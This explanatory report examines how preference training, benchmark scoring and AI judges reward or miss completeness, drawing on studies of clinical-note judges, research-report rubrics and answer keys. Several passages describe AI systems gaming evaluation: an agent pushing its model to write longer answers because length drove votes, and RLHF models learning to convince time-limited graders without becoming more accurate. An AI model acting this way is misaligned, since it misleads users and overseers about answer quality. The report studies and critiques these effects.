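In the second round of RSI Arena, AI agents acted as developers and trained their models on real votes. Each agent received 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model and had three days to improve it. One agent concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and encouraged its model to write more. Another relied on a reward model that, by the agent's own measurement, predicted votes about as well as answer length alone.

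The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash changed most. Its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and its style-controlled rating rose by 172 points relative to an assistant NVIDIA made from the same pretrained model. At equal style, its expected share of votes against NVIDIA's assistant rose from about 23% to 45%. But on 12 capability tests, it closed only another 4 percentage points of the gap between the pretrained model and NVIDIA's assistant.

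The evidence that this is polish without substance is mixed. The rating already adjusts for length, and 61 tokens is only a few sentences, so people may have been glad to get a proper answer. Many of the tests accept only a short answer in a fixed format, so they would not detect better coverage. Other models also improved without giving longer answers. One gained 98 points at almost the same length, and the model trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its median answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with NVIDIA's assistant. The agents had extra time and computing power as well as the votes, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the feedback.

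Training after pretraining changes how models write. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave pretrained models and their finished versions the same openings from essays, news articles and other human texts. They kept only continuations similar in length to the human ones. One AI-text detector flagged 98.5% of the finished models' texts but only 9.2% of the pretrained models'. This comparison covers everything developers do after pretraining, so preference training may account for only part of the difference. The detector also measures how recognisable a style is, not how polished it is.

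### When the grader cannot check

A more serious worry is that training on human approval teaches models to make wrong answers convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this with questions about long stories and with programming problems. People had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether an answer was correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks.

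Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, this training did not improve the explanations, so evaluators often found them unconvincing and said they were unsure. This suggests that a model can become more accurate without people noticing.

The study is now better read as a special case than as evidence about ordinary training, which is how researchers often cited it. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* For the story questions, the program had cut the stories so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model received the question and the argument but never the story.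 When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then repeated one of the experiments with a newer model, complete stories and room to reason before answering. This time accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, instead of falling. When they cut the stories again for the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. Missing information therefore explains why the original model failed to learn the task, but does not by itself explain why its accuracy fell.

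Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has happened in commercial systems trained on user feedback. But they argue that the original study provides little evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training.

The original researchers defended withholding the story as realistic, because human graders cannot read everything either. This defence does not justify the claim about standard training, but it makes the experiment more relevant to the completeness illusion. A reward model that grades an argument without the story can reward only what the argument contains, and the model being trained learns to write persuasive arguments more easily than correct ones. How far the result applies depends on how often real graders lack the source material,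 which neither paper measured.

### Why "I don't know" scores nothing

Besides seeking human votes, developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Why language models hallucinate* argues that most benchmarks encourage guessing. A right answer scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so a model with any chance of being right, however small, has a higher expected score if it answers. The paper compares this to a student guessing in a hard exam. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also concludes that the best strategy under this scoring is never to abstain.

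Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. The first responds "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 10 right, so it scores 70 and ranks higher despite giving 30 wrong answers.

A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this ranking. The examiner chooses a confidence threshold, t, and deducts t/(1−t) points for each error. The expected score for answering is then

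p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% confident can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it does better to say "I don't know" and score 0.

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, 3-point penalty | Better choice with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
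| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | "I don't know" |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | Answer |

Under the new rule, the guessing model scores 70 − 30 × 3 = −20, while the cautious one still scores 60. *Why language models hallucinate* recommends changing the scoring of the benchmarks that dominate leaderboards rather than adding separate tests for false statements, because the existing benchmarks would still reward guessing.

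The proposal works only if a model's confidence roughly tracks its accuracy. A model that is wrong 40% of the time but 90% confident would still answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence carried useful information about errors, which a better scoring rule could use.

RSI Arena included one benchmark that penalises wrong answers, AA-Omniscience. NVIDIA's assistant, which voters rated highest before the adjustment for style, scored −72.5 on it, below the untrained model (−56.7) and all ten of the agents' models. This is only one assistant, and the untrained model often answered incoherently, which may have affected its score. But neither the votes nor an ordinary accuracy score would have revealed the problem.

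Raters may also discourage models from admitting ignorance. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* argues that reward models inherit people's preference for confident, fluent answers over hedged ones, though it relies on earlier work to show that people have this preference. The ratings that Chen and colleagues analysed partly support this, since participants marked down refusals and disclaimers but not caveats.

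The penalty for errors was designed for single questions, and in longer answers it can reward omissions. Suppose a grader checks each claim in the triage memo, adding 1 point if it is correct and deducting 3 if it is wrong. If the model is only 60% sure of what it would write about each of the last three required points, including each claim would change the score by −0.6 on average, while leaving it out scores 0. The highest-scoring memo therefore covers only the other seven required points and doesn't mention that anything is missing.

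Deducting a point for silence would not be enough if the model's only alternative were to guess, because a guess would score −0.6 and silence −1. The grader also has to give a score of 0 to an admitted gap, such as "I found no figure for how often the tool rates a seriously ill patient as non-urgent". The model then scores best by telling the board what it could not establish. But penalizing silence requires knowing which points the memo should have contained.

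## Can an AI judge notice what is missing?

A developer who wants to penalise omissions needs a grader that notices them, and an AI judge is the cheapest option. Some researchers already use AI judges this way. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, lists completeness among the qualities that AI judges score, and defines it as covering the needed information "without important omissions". These scores are meaningful only if a judge gives an answer a lower score when something is missing from it. In recent tests, most judges scored incomplete answers barely lower than the complete versions.

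### Deleted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The task should be easy, because a simple program could have found every missing line by comparing the two texts.

They scored the lists with F1, which penalises wrong entries as well as misses. Suppose ten lines are removed from a 100-line poem. A model that copies out the whole original poem lists every missing line, but its F1 is only 2 × 10 ÷ (100 + 10) ≈ 18%. A model that lists eight of the missing lines and two that were never missing scores 2 × 8 ÷ (10 + 10) = 80%.

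| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.3% | 37.7% | 28.7% |

None of the 14 models scored above 40% on code. Three of them also had to find lines from a Harry Potter dataset that the researchers had inserted into poems and code. They had F1 scores near 99.5% on poems and of at least 86.2% on code. On deletions, the same three scored 30% to 74% on poems and 29% to 36% on code. This comparison exaggerates how much harder deletions are to find, because a line of Harry Potter stands out in code even to someone who never looks at the original. Inserting another line by the same programmer would have been a fairer test.

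Fu and colleagues suspect the attention mechanism, the part of a language model that decides how much each earlier token matters to the one it is processing. For every earlier token j, the model computes a vector called a key, k_j, and compares it with a query vector, q, from the current token:

weight of token j ∝ e^(q·k_j/√d),

where d is the length of the vectors. The better the match, the larger the weight. A deleted line has no tokens in the edited copy, so it has no keys there, and the model has nothing at that spot to give weight to.

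To test this, they put a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed a line. The average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without reasoning, from 35.5% to 52.1% for GPT-4.1 mini, and from 40.2% to 62.1% for Llama 4 Maverick. These gains fit the explanation but don't establish it, because the markers also show where the gaps are and how many there are, which would help even if the explanation were wrong. An evaluator couldn't use markers as a remedy, because they would have to know where a gap was before marking it.

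All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and a current system that can run code could write the comparison program. Even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model could notice what is missing from the triage memo. Fu and colleagues tested only whether models could identify deleted text when they were also given the original, and they warn that solving their benchmark would not prove that a model can notice missing evidence or reasoning.

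### Clinical notes with one fact removed

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* moves closer to real use. Here the judge receives the transcript of a medical consultation and a note, but no complete note to compare it with. The researchers built 500 pairs of notes that differ by a single fact:

1. A model read the transcript, without seeing any note, and listed the facts that a note should contain. Three further checks removed unsupported or trivial items.
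2. A model compared a reference note with the transcript and the list, and repaired the note where they disagreed. This became the intact note.
3. Two models from different companies graded how much each fact mattered clinically, using a written rubric.
4. The researchers made a flawed copy of the intact note by removing one fact, or by adding or altering one. A panel of models then checked the edit.

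In 298 pairs the flawed note lacks a fact, and in the other 202 it has a false or altered one. The consultations involved actors, simulations or invented scenarios rather than real patients. The method in step 1 recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had listed for consultations the researchers wrote themselves, so the lists probably miss little, though they include more than most doctors would write down.

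The main measure is paired discrimination, which is how often a judge scores the flawed note below its intact twin, with ties counting half:

paired discrimination = (flawed note scored lower + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs.

One judge in the study scored the note with the omission lower in 27% of pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%. Counting each tie as half, its result was 0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.585, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

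The researchers tested eight judge designs, all using the same GPT model. The judge checked either only whether the transcript supported everything in the note, or also whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It did this once, or eight times with the results averaged. Each row below changes one of these choices from the row above.

| What the judge does | Paired, added or altered facts | Paired, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Intact notes flagged |
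|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Also checks completeness | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Scores from 0 to 10 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Does so eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight designs, paired discrimination ran from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts and from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Even these figures overstate how well the judges would do in practice, because a hospital has only one note and no intact version to compare it with. The last two columns show the results for single notes. The second judge flagged 40.3% of the notes with an omission, but it also flagged nearly a third of the intact ones. After allowing for repeated runs on the same notes, the researchers could not rule out that the difference was due to chance.

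Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and possibly stronger model, had the same weakness to a lesser degree. With the third design in the table, it scored 0.961 on added or altered facts and 0.683 on omissions. It flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and only 2.1% of the intact ones, a far better result than the GPT model's. Unlike the GPT model, Gemini did some reasoning before it answered, so the improvement may come from the reasoning, the model or both.

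### Why better instructions changed so little

A judge's scores rank notes by how suspect they look, and notes above a set threshold are flagged. If notes with and without omissions get nearly the same scores, lowering the threshold flags more of both.

The researchers showed this most clearly on a separate set of clinical texts in which physicians had labelled wrong statements. When they added a completeness requirement to an otherwise identical prompt, the judge flagged 96.8% of the flawed texts instead of 87.8%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 52.8% to 72.9%. Its AUC, which measures how well it separated flawed from sound texts, hardly changed, going from 0.800 to 0.811.

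Voting helped the judge order the notes slightly better. When it scored each note eight times instead of once, it put the note with the omission lower in 43% of pairs, up from 27%. Most of the increase came from breaking ties, but it broke some of them the wrong way, so paired discrimination rose only from 0.585 to 0.634.

One judge in commercial use was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction did not help. When the researchers also told the judge to report important omissions, it flagged 25.6% of the notes that had one, up from 13.1%. False alarms did not increase, so the new wording did more than move the judge's threshold for flagging notes. But its false-alarm rate was already 12.1%, and its paired discrimination on omissions was still only 0.556.

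They also used a program called GEPA to search for a better prompt. GEPA tries a prompt on examples, reads an account of the mistakes, rewrites the prompt and keeps the new version if it scores better. In the main search, one winning prompt improved paired discrimination by 5.2 percentage points on the notes used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original on new notes. Another gained almost nothing.

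This failure occurred because no judge had room to carry out the method it was given. The winning instructions from an earlier search told the judge to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. That method is sensible but takes a lot of text, and the researchers had allowed every judge only a short answer without prior reasoning.

### Checking one fact at a time

The researchers' explanation for all this is that a judge can answer "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" by searching the note, but has nothing to look up when asked "Is anything missing?"

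They tried two ways of asking such questions. The first is a pipeline, a fixed series of steps. One model, which doesn't see the note, lists the facts in the transcript, about 39 per consultation. Another drops weak or duplicate items and grades the rest by importance. A judge then decides whether each remaining fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if a critical fact is missing. The second method is the earlier GEPA prompt, but the model is now allowed to reason. It does everything in one call and returns a score out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

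| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Intact notes flagged | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| What a flag contains | The missing fact and its importance | A score |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

The single call finds more omissions and costs about a tenth as much, although the pipeline becomes relatively cheaper when it checks several notes on the same consultation. A clinician who gets a flag from the pipeline can go straight to the missing fact, but one who gets a score of 9 has to reread the note against the transcript. The pipeline still misses about three-quarters of omissions, and the single call misses 63%.

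The last step combines 38 verdicts into one, and the method used affects how many omissions the pipeline catches. In a test on notes held back from the prompt searches, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the notes with an omission. A coverage threshold, the more obvious method, caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate, using the same verdicts. One missing fact lowers coverage by only 1/38, or 2.6 percentage points. Intact notes averaged 95.3% coverage and notes with an omission 92.9%, too close for any threshold to separate them well.

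Giving a judge the list is not enough either. When the researchers added the list to an ordinary judge's prompt but still asked for one overall score, paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.570 to 0.634. It reached 0.786 when a judge gave a separate verdict on each item in a similar list. By this comparison, the list accounts for about 30% of the gain (0.064 ÷ 0.216) and the separate verdicts account for the rest.

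The evidence that the single call works for the same reason is weaker. When allowed the same amount of reasoning, an ordinary prompt that never mentions listing facts scored 0.670 in paired discrimination, and the GEPA prompt scored 0.669. The GEPA prompt's demonstrated advantage is that it gives nearly all intact notes a score of exactly 10, which makes a usable threshold possible. The researchers did not test whether the ordinary prompt would do the same.

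The pipeline, however, is poor at catching false statements, because adding a fabrication to a note removes nothing from the list. Its paired discrimination for them was 0.661, compared with 0.978 for the single call. A hospital that used the pipeline would need a second judge for accuracy.

### On notes from real products

The rates in the table come from notes with one planted flaw, and they did not hold for notes that commercial AI scribes wrote. The researchers tested 87 notes in which their earlier audit had confirmed an omission and 174 in which it had found nothing wrong. The single call flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second, and the pipeline flagged 51.7% and 22.4%. Some of the flags in the second group may be correct, since the audit was strict about what it counted as an error and probably passed some notes with real gaps.

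With a new threshold chosen on these notes, the single call caught 32.2% of the omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best of the eight ordinary designs caught 29.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, so the repair roughly halved the false alarms but caught few extra omissions.

Suppose a hospital applies the single call to 1,000 notes, of which 154 have an important omission, the rate in the audit. The call would flag about 50 of those 154 and miss the other 104. It would also flag 44 of the 846 notes without an important omission. At a few cents a note, the check is worth running, as long as nobody treats an unflagged note as complete.

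### A fact that survives elsewhere

Both methods fail when a fact is missing from its proper place but appears elsewhere in the note. In one example, the examination section reads as normal, but the doctor's impression further down still includes the abnormal finding. The pipeline caught none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single call caught four (7.0%), barely above its false-alarm rate on intact notes.

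The pipeline's result follows from its method, which checks whether the fact is in the note. In these pairs, it is. One could fairly object that such a note has no omission for a judge to find. The researchers reply that in 55 of 61 such pairs the remaining mention was under a different heading, so a doctor who checks only the section where the fact belongs would miss it. Missing an allergy this way is dangerous, but in 37 of the 61 pairs the fact was still in the assessment or plan, where a doctor who read the whole note could find it.

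These facts seem better described as misplaced than missing. Leaving out the 57 notes raises the pipeline's detection rate from 24.6% to 30.5% and the single call's from 36.9% to 44.1%, so misplaced facts explain only a small part of what the methods miss. The researchers suggest checking each section of a note separately, but they have not tried this.

### Who ran the test

Sebastian Fox, the study's lead author, works for Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools. The researchers designed the pipeline themselves, and the judge with the instruction about omissions is one of their commercial products. They disclose this and have released the pairs, prompts and judgements for the planted-error tests so others can check the result.

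The pipeline might also do well simply because it lists facts from a transcript, which is how the researchers built the test. Their best evidence against this is that a cruder checker, which used its own prompts and a different model to list the facts, ordered the pairs about as well. They also report that Fox, a physician, sided with the pipeline on all ten disputed notes he was shown, without knowing which judge had reached which verdict. This is weaker evidence because Fox is not independent. An independent clinician has checked the rubric for grading importance but not the judges' verdicts.

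### Do physicians have the same blind spot?

By contrast, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught omissions about as often as factual errors in a planted-error experiment by Biro and colleagues (*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, 2025). They caught between a quarter and a third of each kind, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*.

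This is a problem for any general claim that omissions are harder to see than false statements. Physicians may know what such a message should contain, which would give them a list to check against that other readers lack. They may also have been reading quickly and missed most errors of either kind. The result concerns short messages rather than consultation notes, and no one has yet given physicians and AI judges the same 500 pairs.

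It also doesn't show that physicians are better at finding omissions. Their rate was close to that of the two repaired methods, but the physicians had no source document to consult, and the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. In another study that the researchers cite, clinicians who read medical summaries alongside the source found 50.4% of the omissions.

### When there is no transcript

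When a chatbot answers a patient's question, there is no transcript to check the answer against for omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on this harder problem using two collections of medical answers. In the first, clinicians had marked the omissions in 540 answers to questions about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. The second had 1,281 answers, each with a list of points that clinicians wanted it to include.

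The judges were Llama 3.3 70B, a medical model called OpenBioLLM-70B and GPT-5 Mini. They used a three-point scale, a five-point scale or a checklist. Excluding one circular comparison, their AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Medical training gave OpenBioLLM no advantage. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to read 90% to 92% of all the answers, about what random selection would require.

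As with the clinical notes, better prompts mainly made the judges flag more answers as incomplete. On the second collection, with the three-point scale, adding worked examples and an instruction to look for gaps raised the share of incomplete answers that Llama flagged from 4% to 47%. The same change raised Llama's AUC from 0.53 to 0.63 but lowered GPT-5 Mini's from 0.64 to 0.58. DeLucia and colleagues conclude that such changes never improved the judges' ranking of the answers, which is slightly too strong given Llama's gain.

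When an AI judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, they cited the same omission only 24.6% of the time. Their reasons partly overlapped in 45.2% of cases and were entirely different in 30.2%. In an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge flagged the lack of a list of symptoms that should make the woman stop and seek care. A program that revised the answer using the judge's feedback would add the symptoms but not the clinician's warning.

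This doesn't prove the judge wrong, because two doctors might also name different gaps, and the comparison treats the clinicians' annotations as correct. GPT-5 Mini classified the reasons as matching or not, guided by a few examples the researchers had labelled. For the second collection, another model labelled which of the clinicians' points each answer contained. The first collection's labels of what was missing don't depend on a model, and the judges did worse on that collection, with no AUC above 0.56.

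The checklist results show that the repair for clinical notes depends on where the list comes from. With a list written by clinicians, the judges' AUC was 0.85 to 0.93, but DeLucia and colleagues exclude this comparison as circular, because a model had used the same list to decide which answers were complete. The comparison shows only that models largely agree on whether a given point is in a text. When a model wrote the list from the question, AUC was only 0.50 to 0.51. With that method, GPT-5 Mini flagged nearly every answer, and 34% of the flagged answers were incomplete, the same share as in the whole collection.

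A judge of the triage memo would be somewhere between these situations. It could list the triage study's findings and limits, as the pipeline does with a transcript, and find that the memo doesn't mention the seriously ill patients rated as non-urgent or the fact that the study included no children. But nothing in the study would prompt it to ask what staff should do when the tool goes offline.

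## How can completeness be measured?

Measuring completeness starts with writing a list of required points, because some of them, such as the offline plan for the triage tool, may not appear in any source document and somebody has to think of them. If the list omits a required point, the measurement won't show whether an answer covers it.

### From a list to a score

The evaluator gives each point a weight, checks whether the answer makes it, and calculates

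weighted coverage = total weight of the points the answer makes ÷ total weight of all required points.

Suppose the hospital marks three of its ten points as critical: how often the tool agrees with senior clinicians (point 2), how often it rates a seriously ill patient as non-urgent (point 8), and whether the study's patients resemble the hospital's own (point 9). Each critical point weighs 3 and each of the other seven weighs 1, so the total is 3 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 16. The memo covers one of the critical points and six of the others.

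- Unweighted coverage = 7/10 = 70%
- Weighted coverage = (3 + 6)/16 = 9/16 ≈ 56%

The weight of 3 is a judgement. A weight of 2 would give 8/13, or 62%, and a weight of 10 would give 16/37, or 43%. An evaluator who chooses the weights after seeing the answers can change the score substantially, so it is safer to fix them first. It also helps to tell the board that the memo omits two of the three critical points, which is true whatever the weights are.

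Each point has to be specific enough that two people would reach the same verdict. The memo might pass on "discusses safety" because it mentions regulatory approval, but it would fail on "gives the share of seriously ill patients the tool rated as non-urgent".

Coverage does not measure correctness. A memo that put the tool's agreement with clinicians at 98% instead of 88% would still get credit for point 2, so the evaluator has to report accuracy separately. The triage memo has 100% accuracy and 56% coverage, which average 78%. A memo with 56% accuracy and 100% coverage would have the same average, but its author would need to correct false statements rather than add missing points.

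### Who writes the list?

The hospital could get its list from several places. The table shows how each might do on the triage memo.

| Source of the list | Would probably supply | Could easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | What staff do when the tool goes offline | Matters outside their own work, such as data-protection law |
| Source documents | The error rate for seriously ill patients and the lack of children in the study | The offline plan, which the study has no reason to mention |
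| Pooled answers from several AI systems | Costs, training and waiting times | Any point that all the systems omit |
| A model that sees only the question | Costs, training and regulatory approval | Local facts, such as the share of arrivals who are children |

Experts are expensive, but they know what the decision requires. Source documents work best when the answer is meant to summarise them, which is why listing the facts in a transcript helped AI judges check clinical notes. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes another benchmark that pools several systems' reports on the same question and keeps the requirements that distinguish the systems. This is a sensible way to rank systems, but the list can't include a point that all of them missed.

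A model can write a list from the question alone in seconds, but the evidence for such lists is poor so far. When DeLucia and colleagues gave judges these lists for medical answers, the judges did no better than chance at identifying incomplete answers.

### Lists drawn from many expert reports

Wang and colleagues built their own lists from 3,079 Chinese financial research reports by 64 institutions. Language models extracted the questions each report answers and matched them across reports of the same type, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate. The lists cover 99 types of report and contain 921 questions and 8,160 yes-or-no checkpoints.

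One question about oil and gas producers is which capabilities give a firm an advantage over comparable firms and whether that advantage can last. A complete answer must name the capabilities with figures, compare the firm with named competitors, and say what would sustain or erode the advantage. A report that compares the firm with an industry average instead gets zero for the comparison.

The question has nine checkpoints. Suppose there are three for each part, and an AI report passes all three on capabilities, uses an industry average for the comparison, and passes one of three on whether the advantage can last. Its score for the question is

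(1 + 0 + 1/3) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.44.

Each part counts equally however many checkpoints it has, so splitting a requirement into smaller items doesn't make it more important.

A question that most expert reports of the type address gets a weight of 10, and a rarer one gets 20, because Wang and colleagues wanted to reward deeper analysis. The Pyramid method, an older way of grading summaries, gives more weight to points that appear in more of the reference summaries. Neither rule measures how much a decision depends on a point. Few general reports on triage software might mention children, but that point could reverse this hospital's decision.

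Ten AI agents wrote reports on 98 tasks, and two AI judges scored them separately. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, with 59.5 out of 100 from one judge and 50.6 from the other. MiniMax-M3 came last, with 49.4 and 42.2. The judges ranked 42 of the 45 pairs of agents in the same order, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

The judges agreed on 85.4% of checkpoints, for a kappa of 0.71. Wang and colleagues also asked them to look for flaws in the arguments, such as overstated causes and unsupported conclusions. The median kappa for these flaws was only 0.16, and the researchers left them out of the completeness score. Judges seem to agree much more on whether a report contains something than on whether its reasoning is sound.

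Agreement between two models does not prove that either is right. The first author, a graduate student in finance, checked 300 checkpoint decisions without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed with one judge on 74.3% and the other on 71.7%. These figures understate how often the author would normally agree with the judges, because the sample deliberately included many cases on which the judges differed. The check was also not independent, since an author did it.

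### General criteria or required content?

*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI judge to score every report from 1 to 10 on each of the same 101 checklist items, which cover areas such as scope, reasoning, structure and style. For each of the 50 tasks, the judge also receives a list of what an adequate report should contain. One expert in the field drafts this list and another reviews it.

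To see which of these materials helped, Han and colleagues compared the scores of five AI judges with experts' ratings of 45 reports. Each row of the table adds something to the row above, except the last, which compares the experts with each other.

| What the judge had to work with | Correlation with experts' ratings | Agreement on which of two reports is better |
|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall judgement | 0.63 | 68% |
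| Broad dimensions of quality | 0.66 | 77% |
| The 101 fixed items | 0.64 | 76% |
| Required content for the task | 0.73 | 84% |
| Experts compared with each other | 0.81 | 79% |

The 101 items brought the judges no closer to the experts than the broad dimensions had. The required content brought them closer and also made the five judges more consistent with each other. The sample is small, but the results suggest that a long checklist is of limited use if it could apply to any report.

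Han and colleagues also found that all 16 systems they tested scored higher on format and style than on fulfilling the request, by 2.4 to 3.2 points out of 10. Scores were particularly low on scope because the reports often didn't state their assumptions or what they left out. The gap may be partly due to the style items being easier. The systems tested, which include GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are also no longer the newest.

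Some evaluators don't use a list of required points. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge rate comprehensiveness from 0 to 4, based on whether a report covered its topic without major omissions. Four commercial systems averaged between 3.16 and 3.80, or 79% to 95% of the maximum, while the best agents in RubricAtlas scored only 50% to 60%. The systems, subjects and scales all differ, so the gap does not prove that the judge was too generous. However, a score of 3.80 does not show what is missing.

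Fan and colleagues adjusted the judge's instructions until its scores came close to those of three human experts. This makes the judge a cheaper substitute for the experts, but matching their scores would not correct for an omission they overlooked. The method's separate score for repetition is more useful. The judge compares pairs of paragraphs and lowers this score when they overlap, so repetition is visible even in a report that scores well for comprehensiveness.

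### Does the score respond to the right things?

An evaluator can test a measure of completeness by changing a report in a known way. Deleting required content should lower the score, and adding irrelevant or repeated text should not raise it.

In 30 reports, Wang and colleagues deleted every passage that answered a chosen question, then had both judges score the whole report again. For the 27 chosen questions that were on the final lists, the average score fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with the other. Scores for questions whose answers lost no text changed by about 0.03, roughly as much as when the judges scored an unchanged report twice, so the drop was specific to the missing content.

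The score fell for only 20 of the 27 questions with the first judge and 22 with the second, so the test did not fully succeed. In some of the other cases, the score may already have been low, or another passage may have answered part of the question.

For the second test, the researchers lengthened reports by adding 40% irrelevant text or duplicating paragraphs. The table shows the change in score out of 100, minus the change when the judge rescored the original report.

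| Added text | First judge (95% interval) | Second judge (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Repeated | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

Neither kind of padding detectably raised the score, but with only 30 reports the test could have missed a rise of up to about 3 points. That matters because longer reports did score higher in the main experiment. After adjusting for the task and the agent, doubling a report's length went with a score about 6.4 points higher with the first judge and 4.0 with the second (coefficients of 9.2 and 5.7 on the natural logarithm of length).

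Longer answers may have scored higher because they contained more analysis. If length itself raised scores at the first judge's rate, 40% more text would add about 3.1 points (9.2 × ln 1.4), which is close to the smallest effect the padding test could detect. The test therefore can't rule out a modest reward for length.

Both kinds of padding, material on another subject and paragraphs copied word for word, were also fairly easy to spot. A model that pads the triage memo is more likely to write another paragraph about licence fees. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this kind of on-topic padding. A stricter test would add true, relevant sentences that cover no more of the required points, and the score should stay the same.

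### The list has gaps too

A single expert report is a poor basis for a list of questions. In RubricAtlas, one report addressed about half of the questions collected for its type, while three together addressed 79% and ten addressed 96%. Wang and colleagues collected these questions from the reports themselves, usually about 30 per type, so the percentages don't account for any question that none of the reports raised.

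A short list can also make AI reports look better than they are. When the researchers counted only the questions in the expert report behind each task, the agents' scores rose by 10.5 points on average, and about one in five pairs of agents switched order. Equally short lists of randomly chosen questions raised scores by only 1.2 points. The difference is partly because a single expert report contains more of the common questions, which the agents answered better.

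Asking a model to review the list is unlikely to fix this. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, smaller models that repaired vocabulary answer keys restored few of the entries that researchers had removed. GPT-5.1, a stronger reviewer, found deliberate omissions 57% of the time on the same kind of task, but it also proposed additions to 84% of the keys that were already complete according to the reference. Some of those additions may have been right, because the reference, a dictionary-like database, lacks some valid synonyms.

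The researchers therefore tried a task with no such uncertainty, in which the reviewer could see all 15 candidate words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". GPT-5.1 found planted omissions 64% of the time and proposed additions to 54% of the complete keys, a difference that could be due to chance. This comparison puts the reviewer at a disadvantage, because any addition to a complete key counts as a false alarm, whereas a correct repair has to name a word that the researchers removed.

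These results have a limited scope because most of the paper's experiments used small open models that gave a single answer without reasoning first. Reasoning made a large difference when a compact rule defined the list. When GPT-5.1 had to list every word that satisfied the rule, it scored an F1 of 0.67 without reasoning and 0.98 with it, about the same as when it judged the words one at a time. With reasoning, it could presumably apply the rule to each word before writing the list.

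Reasoning helped less reliably when models had to write tests for computer programs, where no short rule generates the answer. Claude Opus 4.8's tests improved from an F1 of 0.65 to 0.86, but it reached 0.96 when judging programs directly. GPT-5.1 did not improve. Listing the required points for a hospital memo is probably more like writing these tests, because no rule as simple as "contains a double letter" will produce the point about children.

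The paper also reports on 43,227 items in a school-assessment system that relied on model-written answer keys. Among the errors found in the keys, 316 were omissions and 33 were wrong inclusions. The grader behind this count repeated its fail verdicts on such items just 25% of the time, so the roughly ten-to-one ratio of omissions to wrong inclusions is only a rough indication.

Gaps in a list do more damage if developers train a model on it. In a number task, models trained on a model-written key that contained 93% of the right answers ended up 1.9 percentage points less accurate than models trained on a complete key. The model-written key also had a few wrong entries, so omissions may not explain the whole loss.

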